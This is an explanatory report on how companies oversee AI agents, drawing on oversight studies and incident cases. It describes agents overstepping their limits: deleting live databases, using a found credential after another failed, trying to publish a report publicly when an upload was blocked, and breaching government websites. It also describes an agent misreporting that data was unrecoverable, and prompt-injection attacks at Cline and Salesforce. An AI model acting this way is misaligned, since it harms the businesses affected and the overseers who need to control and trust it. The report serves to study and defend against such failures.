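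Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully reviewers think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

In the billing task, the agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code didn't subtract the refunds. A participant could rerun the supplied example, see the right total and feel sure that the code worked. That participant would have perceived and behavioural oversight, but not effective oversight. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not expose the defect. A test with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would expose it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives $50.

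Participants did at least one check of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those, the participant misread the evidence. Most failures therefore came from checks that could not reveal the defect.

Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. A company choosing a reviewer should probably look for someone who knows the subject, even if they rarely use agents.

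Like the testers who approved dangerous commands, the participants had little to lose if they missed a defect. But their task was easier than reviewing most office work, because they had only one short function to check and written requirements to check it against.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

A reviewer can check how the agent did the work as well as the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an agent that uses a web browser and keeps a long record of its steps and screenshots. In the first study, 12 people found the record tiring to read and missed small errors that changed the result. One task compared the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets for a family. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

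The researchers then tested three shorter displays, again with 12 people.

| Display | What it shows | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps as linked boxes | 39 per cent | 92 per cent | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52 per cent | 83 per cent | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65 per cent | 100 per cent | 8.7 minutes |

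The ranking is tentative because each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the right page but not that it misread the price.

In the last study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the full record, with links between them. Another 12 people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the ordinary record, a difference of only two answers in 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the good answers.

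With the new interface, participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The checklist may be partly responsible, because it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

The researchers wrote the checklists and highlighted the evidence by hand. Software that did this automatically could make further mistakes. All the participants worked at one large technology firm and had used agents before, so the results may not apply to other workers.

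### How developers review agents' work

People at work have less time for each answer than participants in an experiment. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers' methods of oversight were setting limits before the agent started, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents work, probably because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. Developers now give agents much longer tasks, so their habits may have changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all the studies of oversight it draws on predate agents that work for long periods.

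The developers talked about review more than the other three. They found it hard because they had to understand code they hadn't written. They also had to review the code again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. At 15 minutes per review, an output that needs two corrections takes 45 minutes to review.

To keep up, the developers took shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and some skimmed the changes or the agent's summary. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

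Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, since nobody can read everything, but two of them failed in the experiments. The supplied tests missed every hidden defect in the programming study, and people accepted wrong answers about prices because the process behind them looked reasonable. The interviews can't show how often such errors get through in practice.

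### Does reviewing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents, as they are now designed, makes people worse at overseeing them. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual happens.

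Later research identified two related problems. People watch a machine less closely when it is usually right, which is called automation complacency. They can also fall "out of the loop", losing track of what the machine is doing so that they can't easily take over. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make both problems worse, because agents produce long records faster than anyone can read them and send repeated approval requests.

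They also warn of a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve work that is well written but wrong, and a developer trains its next model on those approvals, the model may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. This risk is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions over many steps, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and can't fix fatigue or a lack of expertise. The browser-agent study supports this point, since the better interface made people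 more confident without helping them catch more errors.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-aligned models would make oversight unnecessary only with advances nobody has demonstrated. They add that training models on the preferences of reviewers whose skills have weakened could make the problem worse.

The evidence is stronger for lapses in attention than for a lasting loss of skill. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed only one of 11. This fits automation complacency, though the second group had only six people.

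Participants also improved after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, from catching 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. That gives the first objection some support, at least when people find out what they missed, which often doesn't happen at work. None of these experiments followed people for months, so they can't show whether regular reviewing erodes skill.

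### 120 outputs and 30 hours of review

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer runs out of time. If a company has 20 agents that each produce six outputs a day, and each output takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 30 hours a day, or nearly four people working full time. Even if reviewing each task is worthwhile, as in the earlier calculation of staff time, reviewing all of them may take more hours than the company has.

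The table assumes that 12 of the 120 outputs are wrong and that reviewers recognise half the errors in what they read, roughly as in the browser-agent study. One reviewer with six hours a day can read 24 outputs.

| What the company reviews | Time per day | Wrong outputs read | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30 hours | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| A random 24 | 6 hours | 2.4 on average | 1.2 | 10.8 |
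| The riskiest 24, if they include 8 of the wrong ones | 6 hours | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Even when people review every output, they miss the errors they don't recognise. Review also tends to become a formality, because one reviewer given all 120 outputs has only three minutes for each. *Queue & AI* (2026), a theoretical model, predicts that reviewers let more safe-looking outputs through unchecked as the queue grows.

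A random sample can show how often the agents are wrong, though it misses most errors because nobody reads the other 96 outputs. Over 20 working days the reviewer reads 480 outputs, of which about 48 are wrong, and notices 24. The company would estimate an error rate of 5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. To correct for this, it can plant known errors among the outputs, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches half of them, the company should double its estimate. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

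Ordinary software, rather than an AI model, should draw the sample of work that people check. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked four models to pick about 1 per cent of customer requests at random. One model chose predictably, and the others rarely chose any.

Reviewing the riskiest outputs finds more errors per hour, but misses those that look safe. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ordering 720 answers for review, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. Random order left 80 per cent of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk left about 60 per cent, which is the best possible result because 144 reviews could catch at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers.

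Another ranking also favoured errors that were serious and easy to correct. It did equally well overall, but missed all 60 answers that distorted the scope of a claim, for example by applying it too broadly. The researchers created the errors themselves and no people reviewed the answers, so the study shows that a ranking can miss a whole type of error, but not how many errors it would miss this way in a real company.

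Reviewers can reduce that blind spot by combining methods, such as reading the 20 riskiest outputs and four random ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar approach for US food-assistance payments. Reviewing only the cases that AI flagged brought 17 to 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, depending on how many errors the AI detected. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number of jurisdictions to between 25 and 27.

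Some AI companies already rely heavily on automated systems to select which work people review. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. In this example, one reviewer can keep up with four agents, so a company that wants a person to review everything would have to pause the other 16 or add four reviewers.

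### Design changes that have been tested

The largest improvement came from an interactive graph of the agent's steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built software that creates this graph from the record of a finished task. Twenty regular users of agents judged whether the agent had done its work correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65 per cent) and in seven of 23 with only the chat (30 per cent).

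Wu and colleagues' graph may have helped more than the flowcharts did because reviewers could open a step, see its inputs and outputs, and run it again. How much it helped also depended on the kind of error. In one task, a mistake in the prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles. The graph made this visible, and five of six people caught it, compared with one of six without the graph. In another task, the agent treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a real European location. The graph helped little there, with three of six people catching the error, compared with two of six without it.

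Every task in this study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the graph also makes people reject good work.

How people checked also mattered. Those who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. The participants chose their own methods, so the more careful people may have been the ones who compared sources. Still, it takes little effort to ask a reviewer of the invoice for 120 chairs to open the purchase order as well as the agent's summary.

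Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. After participants in the programming experiment saw their results, they were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. At work, planted errors could provide the same kind of feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues list many other remedies, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, but most have not been tested with agents. One remedy with some support is to make reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar measures reduced overreliance on AI advice, though people may like such systems less. For the chair invoice, the reviewer would look up the order and write down the amount due before opening the agent's answer.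 This takes extra time, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be expensive.

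## What has gone wrong in practice?

Reviewing an agent's finished work cannot prevent damage it does while working. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live databases, reportedly took a service offline, and exposed a credential that an outsider used to publish altered software. Most of these agents had more access than their tasks required.

The incidents have three main causes. An agent can do the job it was given badly. It can follow a prompt injection, an instruction planted in something it reads. Or it can exceed its instructions, often to get past an obstacle. The causes can overlap, but they call for different fixes. For example, screening emails for planted instructions won't stop an agent from deleting the wrong database on its own.

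| Case | The agent's task | Main cause | Harm | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025 | Changing a live system | Honest error (disputed) | A 13-hour outage, by one account | A second person's approval |
| Cline, February 2026 | Sorting problem reports from the public | Prompt injection | An unauthorised software release | Read-only access |
| Salesforce, disclosed September 2025 | Handling sales enquiries | Prompt injection | Customer records at risk | An up-to-date list of permitted destinations |
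| ServiceNow, disclosed January 2026 | Various business tasks | A flaw in checking who the user was | None known | Proof of identity and narrower privileges |
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application | Exceeding instructions | A live database deleted, then recovered | Separation of test and live data |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine job in a test environment | Exceeding instructions | A 30-hour outage | A narrow credential and a delay before deletion |

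### Amazon's disputed outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The service, AWS Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Amazon told The Decoder that the interruption affected only one of its two regions in mainland China.

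Amazon rejects the newspaper's account and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon's statement leaves out what Kiro did, and an agent can make a bad choice that it is able to carry out only because its role is badly configured. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, who didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, so it evidently agrees that this control was missing.

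### Planted instructions at Cline and Salesforce

Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a separate agent in December 2025 to sort the problem reports that anyone can file on its GitHub page. Sorting reports requires reading them and perhaps adding a label, but this agent could also run commands on its host computer. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), a stranger could therefore plant an instruction in a report to gain control of that computer and, indirectly, access to the credentials Cline uses to publish its software.

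Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January. Cline did nothing for 39 days, until Khan made the flaw public. It then removed the agent within half an hour and tried to revoke the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one. The dashboard it used to check showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked. Eight days later somebody used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

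People downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The headline's count of machines is probably too high, since one machine can account for several downloads. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without the user's consent. Cline found no malicious code and no sign that anyone had taken users' data, but whoever held the credential could have published something much worse.

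Least privilege would have prevented most of this. Cline now says that letting a model run commands while it reads text from strangers is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (access to the command line). It plans to give any future automation of this kind read-only access. It also now tests that revoked credentials no longer work instead of relying on a dashboard.

The Salesforce flaw, known as ForcedLeak, put customer data at risk in a similar way. Companies that use Agentforce can collect sales enquiries through a public web form, and an agent may later read them. Noma Security researchers found that an instruction planted in an enquiry could make the agent send customer records to an outside server. The data at risk included email addresses and information about pending sales, according to SC Media.

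Salesforce already limited where data could go, but it had not kept its rules up to date, and a domain they relied on had expired. By 8 September 2025 the company had secured the domain again and begun to block output to untrusted addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

Itay Ravia, the head of the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that Salesforce's ForcedLeak flaw was a variant of EchoLeak, which his group had found earlier in Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak was a "zero-click" flaw, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. Advising staff about suspicious links is little help against such flaws, because the agent reads the message for them.

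### ServiceNow's agents and the wrong user

The ServiceNow flaw, which its discoverers at the security firm AppOmni called BodySnatcher, let an outsider pose as an employee and start agents in that person's name without having to mislead a model. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports that if the employee was an administrator, the outsider could create new accounts for later use.

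AppOmni found the flaw in October 2025, and ServiceNow had fixed it on most of the systems it hosts by the end of that month. CyberScoop gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow disclosed it in January, saying it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have been vulnerable to the flaw recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, because the request would have looked valid to the agent. Putting the user's name in the agent's credential wouldn't have helped either, because it would have been the wrong name. The record classes the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". Narrower privileges would have reduced the damage even after the identity check failed.

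### A test with 720 attempts

The most favourable evidence on prompt injection comes from a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned and published. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent comes across a planted instruction while working on another task, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or enabling fraud. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand.

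The test compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, both with and without their permission classifiers (auto mode for Claude Code, Auto-review for Codex).

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded against Claude | Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| With the classifier | 0 per cent (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 5.83 per cent |
| With permission checks off | 0.09 per cent (average of Anthropic's latest models) | 19.03 per cent |

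The classifier explains little of the zero success rate against Claude, because attacks almost never worked on these models even without it. Without auto-review, attacks worked much more often on GPT-5.6 Sol, and auto-review lowered their success rate by about 70 per cent. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks than that auto mode would stop an attack once a model had been fooled.

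The 5.83 per cent success rate (42 of 720 attempts) is for a single attempt, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who sent a company 50 documents with planted instructions would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, since real attempts aren't independent and a trick that fails once will often fail again.

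None of the 720 attempts against Claude succeeded, but they were ten runs each of only 72 scenarios, so the result is also less certain than it would be with 720 different attacks. An attack could still work in up to about 4 per cent of similar scenarios.

The test didn't cover the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can tune them against the model a company uses. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change them.

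Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack that, by his report, succeeds against auto mode 80 per cent of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). A company should read the zero as a result for one fixed set of attacks, and limit what an agent can reach in case a new attack succeeds.

### Deleted databases

No attacker was involved in the two deletions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

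The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so an agent that ignores a freeze can destroy only test data.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for tests, when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post from PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, the agent then found another credential on the user's machine and, without being asked to delete anything, used it to delete the storage volume that held the database.

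An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, then spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later.

Any of several controls could have prevented the harm. The credential gave access to the whole Railway account, although Railway also offers credentials limited to a single project. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API. This is probably the most dependable fix, because it works even if the agent misunderstands its task and has too much access.

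Afterwards, each man asked his agent to explain itself. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. These explanations are weak evidence of the cause, and the log of tool calls is a better source. A model asked why it did something will write a plausible answer whether or not it is true, and Replit's agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

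### When a blocked agent finds another way

The PocketOS agent met an obstacle and got round it with access that nobody had meant it to use. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude inside the company that auto mode's classifier stopped:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of AI chips.
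- An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

The failed upload is the clearest case of an agent exceeding its instructions to finish a task. Publishing the report would have made it available to its intended readers, but also to everyone else. Choosing the administrator role would also have completed the request, but it would have granted far more access than the employee wanted. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude was trying to do when it attempted the mass shutdown, so that could have been an honest mistake. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the classifier, so they show that such actions happen, but not how often or how many got past it.

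OpenAI has reported a more serious case, although it happened during internal training and evaluation, not in a customer's business. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but didn't reach individuals' medical records. The breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

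OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August and notified Medicare on 10 September. It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Companies that run agents on ordinary business tasks usually give them narrower goals, so the case is weak evidence of how often such agents would do this. But it shows that an agent with an open internet connection can cause harm outside the organisation that runs it.

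### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Press reports can't show how often agents fail, because neither the total number of failures nor the number of tasks is public. Suppose the press reports 20 serious incidents in a year. If these are a tenth of the real total and agents ran 100 million tasks, the failure rate is two per million tasks. If they are a thousandth of the total and agents ran 10 million tasks, the rate is 2,000 per million.

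Companies have little reason to publicise failures, and they may not know about them. OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches only when it reviewed past activity after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It disclosed another breach of an Australian agency on 2 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). A rise in reported incidents can therefore mean that companies are looking harder for them.

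OpenAI has said that the AI industry has no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed. Answers from every large developer would help, but they would cover only the developers' own use of their models.

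Public incident databases inherit these gaps and add mistakes. The OECD, for example, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries of news reports. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts at least two outages, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". Disclosed flaws, such as those at Salesforce and ServiceNow, also make incidents harder to count, because a flaw that nobody exploited is not a failure in use.

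Reid and colleagues point out that researchers often disagree about how to measure the failure rate of even a single agent. A company can measure this better for its own agents, because it knows how many sessions they ran and can check a random sample. Sampling works for common errors, but it is likely to miss rare disasters. If one session in 100,000 deletes live data, a check of 1,000 random sessions has a 99 per cent chance of missing every deletion. Blocked deletions and refused requests for extra access should be much more common than disasters, so a company that counts them has a better chance of noticing the danger before it loses data.

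## Who answers for a company's agents?

If an agent cancels the wrong orders, somebody has to stop it, explain what happened and pay for the damage. Most of this falls to the company using the agent, even when a vendor runs it. Few AI-specific laws cover the problem yet, because the EU has postponed its detailed rules on high-risk uses until December 2027. For now, companies rely mainly on their own records, voluntary guidance, contracts and ordinary law.

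### What an agent registry records

An agent registry is a company's list of its agents. In Microsoft's Agent 365, an entry for an agent from a connected platform shows what the agent is, where it came from, who owns it and which tools it uses. For some platforms, Microsoft also shows what people asked the agent to do, which models, tools and other agents it called, and whether it succeeded.

ServiceNow's rival product, AI Control Tower, issues each agent an "AI Passport". Gillin describes this as a cryptographically signed credential that lists the agent's identity, permitted actions and systems, and accountable owner. Other systems can check the passport while the agent works, whereas a registry entry is mainly for administrators to consult. The passport limits an agent only in systems that check it. ServiceNow has based it on open specifications so that other vendors' products can check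 it too.

Both products record an owner, but the record helps only if the owner knows what the agent does and can stop it. Reid and colleagues argue that each agent needs someone who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. For the agent that checks chair invoices, that person should probably be the head of accounts, even if an engineer built it.

### 50 million registrations

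Microsoft says organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November. The figure is a count of registrations, so it doesn't measure how much companies use agents.

Some entries take little deliberate effort, because Agent 365 automatically adds a platform's agents once a company connects that platform. Others may be older agents that moved to Agent 365. *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) announced that Microsoft would retire an earlier registration interface on 15 June, and that agents would stop working unless their owners registered them again. Microsoft also counts small customised versions of its Copilot assistant as agents, and an employee can make one for a single project and then forget it.

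Some agents can also be used far more than others. Suppose a company has 1,000 registered agents, of which 900 run once a month and 100 run 200 times a day. In a 30-day month, those 100 agents account for 600,000 of the 600,900 sessions. To find its risks, a company should count the sessions in which each agent changed something.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

Staff can run agents that never appear in the registry, which vendors call "shadow AI". For example, a developer might install OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a work laptop without telling anyone.

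Agent 365 lists the devices running OpenClaw, and administrators can block it with Intune, Microsoft's device-management software. Microsoft is extending these controls to other agents, including Claude Code and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. ServiceNow looks for agents through more than 400 connectors to other vendors' products and also detects shadow AI.

A device scan can find a program on a company laptop, while a connector can find an agent that the marketing team built inside its sales software. Neither is likely to find an agent on an employee's home computer that logs in with the employee's password, because the company's systems record the agent's activity as the employee's. The only clue may be very fast activity under that person's account, such as hundreds of requests a minute.

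### When the owner leaves

An agent can keep running after its owner has left the company. Suppose a payroll specialist builds an agent that answers colleagues' questions about their payslips, then leaves. When the tax rates change in January, the agent continues to quote the old ones, and complaints go to a mailbox nobody reads.

In August 2025, Microsoft announced tools for finding, blocking and deleting ownerless agents, and promised to let administrators assign new owners from that October (Microsoft, *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls*, 2025). Administrators can now also use a rule to transfer many ownerless agents at once to the former owners' managers (Pentyala, *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules*, 2026), but the rule covers only agents made with Agent Builder, the tool for customising Copilot. They can reassign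 shared agents individually if the agents come from Agent Builder or Copilot Studio, but not from other platforms.

Bulk transfer fills in the owner field, but a manager who receives forty agents overnight doesn't know what they do. According to Microsoft, the new owner can also open any files the previous owner uploaded to the agent, so the payroll specialist's manager might get salary data they have no right to see. Somebody should check the files before the transfer.

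If nobody wants the agent, the company can retire it. Deletion can't be undone, and deleting an Agent Builder agent also removes its files. A company that may later have to explain the agent's answers should block it, then save the necessary records before deleting it. The company should also check what else depends on the agent. Microsoft's *Exercise 1* teaches staff to use the Agent 365 map, which shows how agents connect to each other and to company resources.

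Stopping a lead agent doesn't necessarily stop its subagents. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass from each agent to those it started. As a backup, they suggest a time limit after which every subagent stops by itself, and a cap on how many can run at once.

### Why a block may not stop an agent

When an administrator blocks an agent in Microsoft's registry, the effect depends on where the agent was built. If it was built in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio, the block covers Copilot Chat and other products where people use it, such as Outlook and Teams. If it was built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft warns that the block affects only Copilot Chat. A Foundry agent that also answers customers on a company's website could presumably keep doing so.

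ServiceNow offers three levels of intervention, all of which work through the agent's access:

| Action | How ServiceNow does it | Effect on an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Revokes the tokens for its sessions | It loses the access it is using now |
| Restrict | Limits it to approved tools and addresses | It could still read invoices but not pay them |
| Deactivate | Revokes its credentials | It can't log in until somebody restores it |

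An administrator who restores the agent has to record a reason. Restricting an agent is useful when the company isn't yet sure that something is wrong, since stopping all invoice work because of one odd payment could be expensive. But the agent may still be able to use a separate key for another system, as with Entra identities.

A company can test its controls by starting a harmless session, pressing the stop button and timing how long the agent keeps making tool calls. It should also check, as Cline now does, that revoked credentials no longer work.

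### One customer record, three vendors

An agent's work often passes through systems from several vendors. *如何管控企业级AI代理* ("How to control enterprise AI agents"; 卿云, 2026), a Chinese version of an HPCwire article, gives the example of an agent that fetches customer data from Snowflake, a data-storage company. The agent sends the data to another AI service for analysis, then updates a record in Oracle's business software.

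Suppose the update cuts a customer's credit limit from $50,000 to $5,000, and the customer complains. An investigator might find the following:

| System | What its log might show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | The agent read this customer's data | Where the data went next |
| The AI service | A request and an answer | How the service reached the answer, and what happened afterwards |
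| Oracle | The agent changed the limit | Why |

If one agent makes all three calls, the log on its platform can connect them. That log shows what the agent sent to the AI service and what came back, but not the service's internal steps, which run on another company's computers. If the AI service is itself an agent and updates Oracle directly, the first agent's log doesn't contain the update either.

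The vendors' audit tools don't close this gap. Snowflake's *AI Governance*, for example, describes a page where administrators can see who accessed which data through agents and who changed an agent's settings. The page covers only Snowflake's coding tool and the agents within one Snowflake account, so it can't show what Oracle did with the result.

Matching the logs by time is unreliable on a busy system. If Snowflake recorded 60 reads of customer data in the minute before the change, any of them could be the one investigators need. A better method is to give each task a reference number that the agent attaches to every request and every system records. The planned Transaction Tokens standard would support this. Until vendors adopt it or something similar, a company can at least require each vendor by contract to keep the relevant logs and hand them over after an incident.

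Dataiku, which sells software for data analysis, launched a product in September that monitors agents built with other companies' technology. 卿云 questions how much control it provides, since a company that can watch an agent can't necessarily stop it.

### Three tiers of control

Control weakens as agents' work crosses company boundaries. The framework that the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026 explains why. In it, Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules all the agents share.

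| Tier | Who makes the rules | Example | Why agents' owners trust each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | An insurer's internal claims process | They belong to the same organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on them | A marketplace where buyers' and sellers' agents meet | A shared framework vouches for them |
| Open environments | Nobody has overall authority | An agent that deals with strangers' agents online | They verify each other, or don't trust each other |

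A company takes on new risks at each tier and keeps the old ones. In the first tier, it can change or stop every agent. In a marketplace, it can only report another firm's agent to the operator, and on the open internet there may be nobody to report it to.

A company can change tier without noticing. When the agent checking the chair invoice emails the supplier, a person may answer. If the supplier later has an agent answer its email, the company's agent will be dealing with an agent the company doesn't govern, even though the company itself has changed nothing.

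Renting an agent can still fall in the first tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the customer and the vendor that runs the agent as jointly deploying one agent. This classification is reasonable for deciding which technical controls a company can use, but it doesn't settle who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

### Four practices under strain

Groups of agents make four management practices harder, according to Reid and colleagues. For a company that governs all its agents, they suggest controls for each:

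| Practice | How it fails | Some of the proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: working out which agent caused something and who is responsible | The evidence is spread across several agents | One log of the whole chain, and an identity for each running agent that leads to a named owner |
| Authorisation: making sure agents act with permission | An agent acts on a request from another that had no right to make it | Narrower permissions at each delegation, with a new check before each sensitive action |
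| Oversight: letting people see and intervene | Agents produce more than people can read or piece together | Limits on reviewers' workload, readable summaries of handoffs, and authority to stop agents and undo their actions |
| Evaluation: testing whether the system is fit for use | Every agent passes its own test but the group fails | Tests of the complete system, including deliberate faults |

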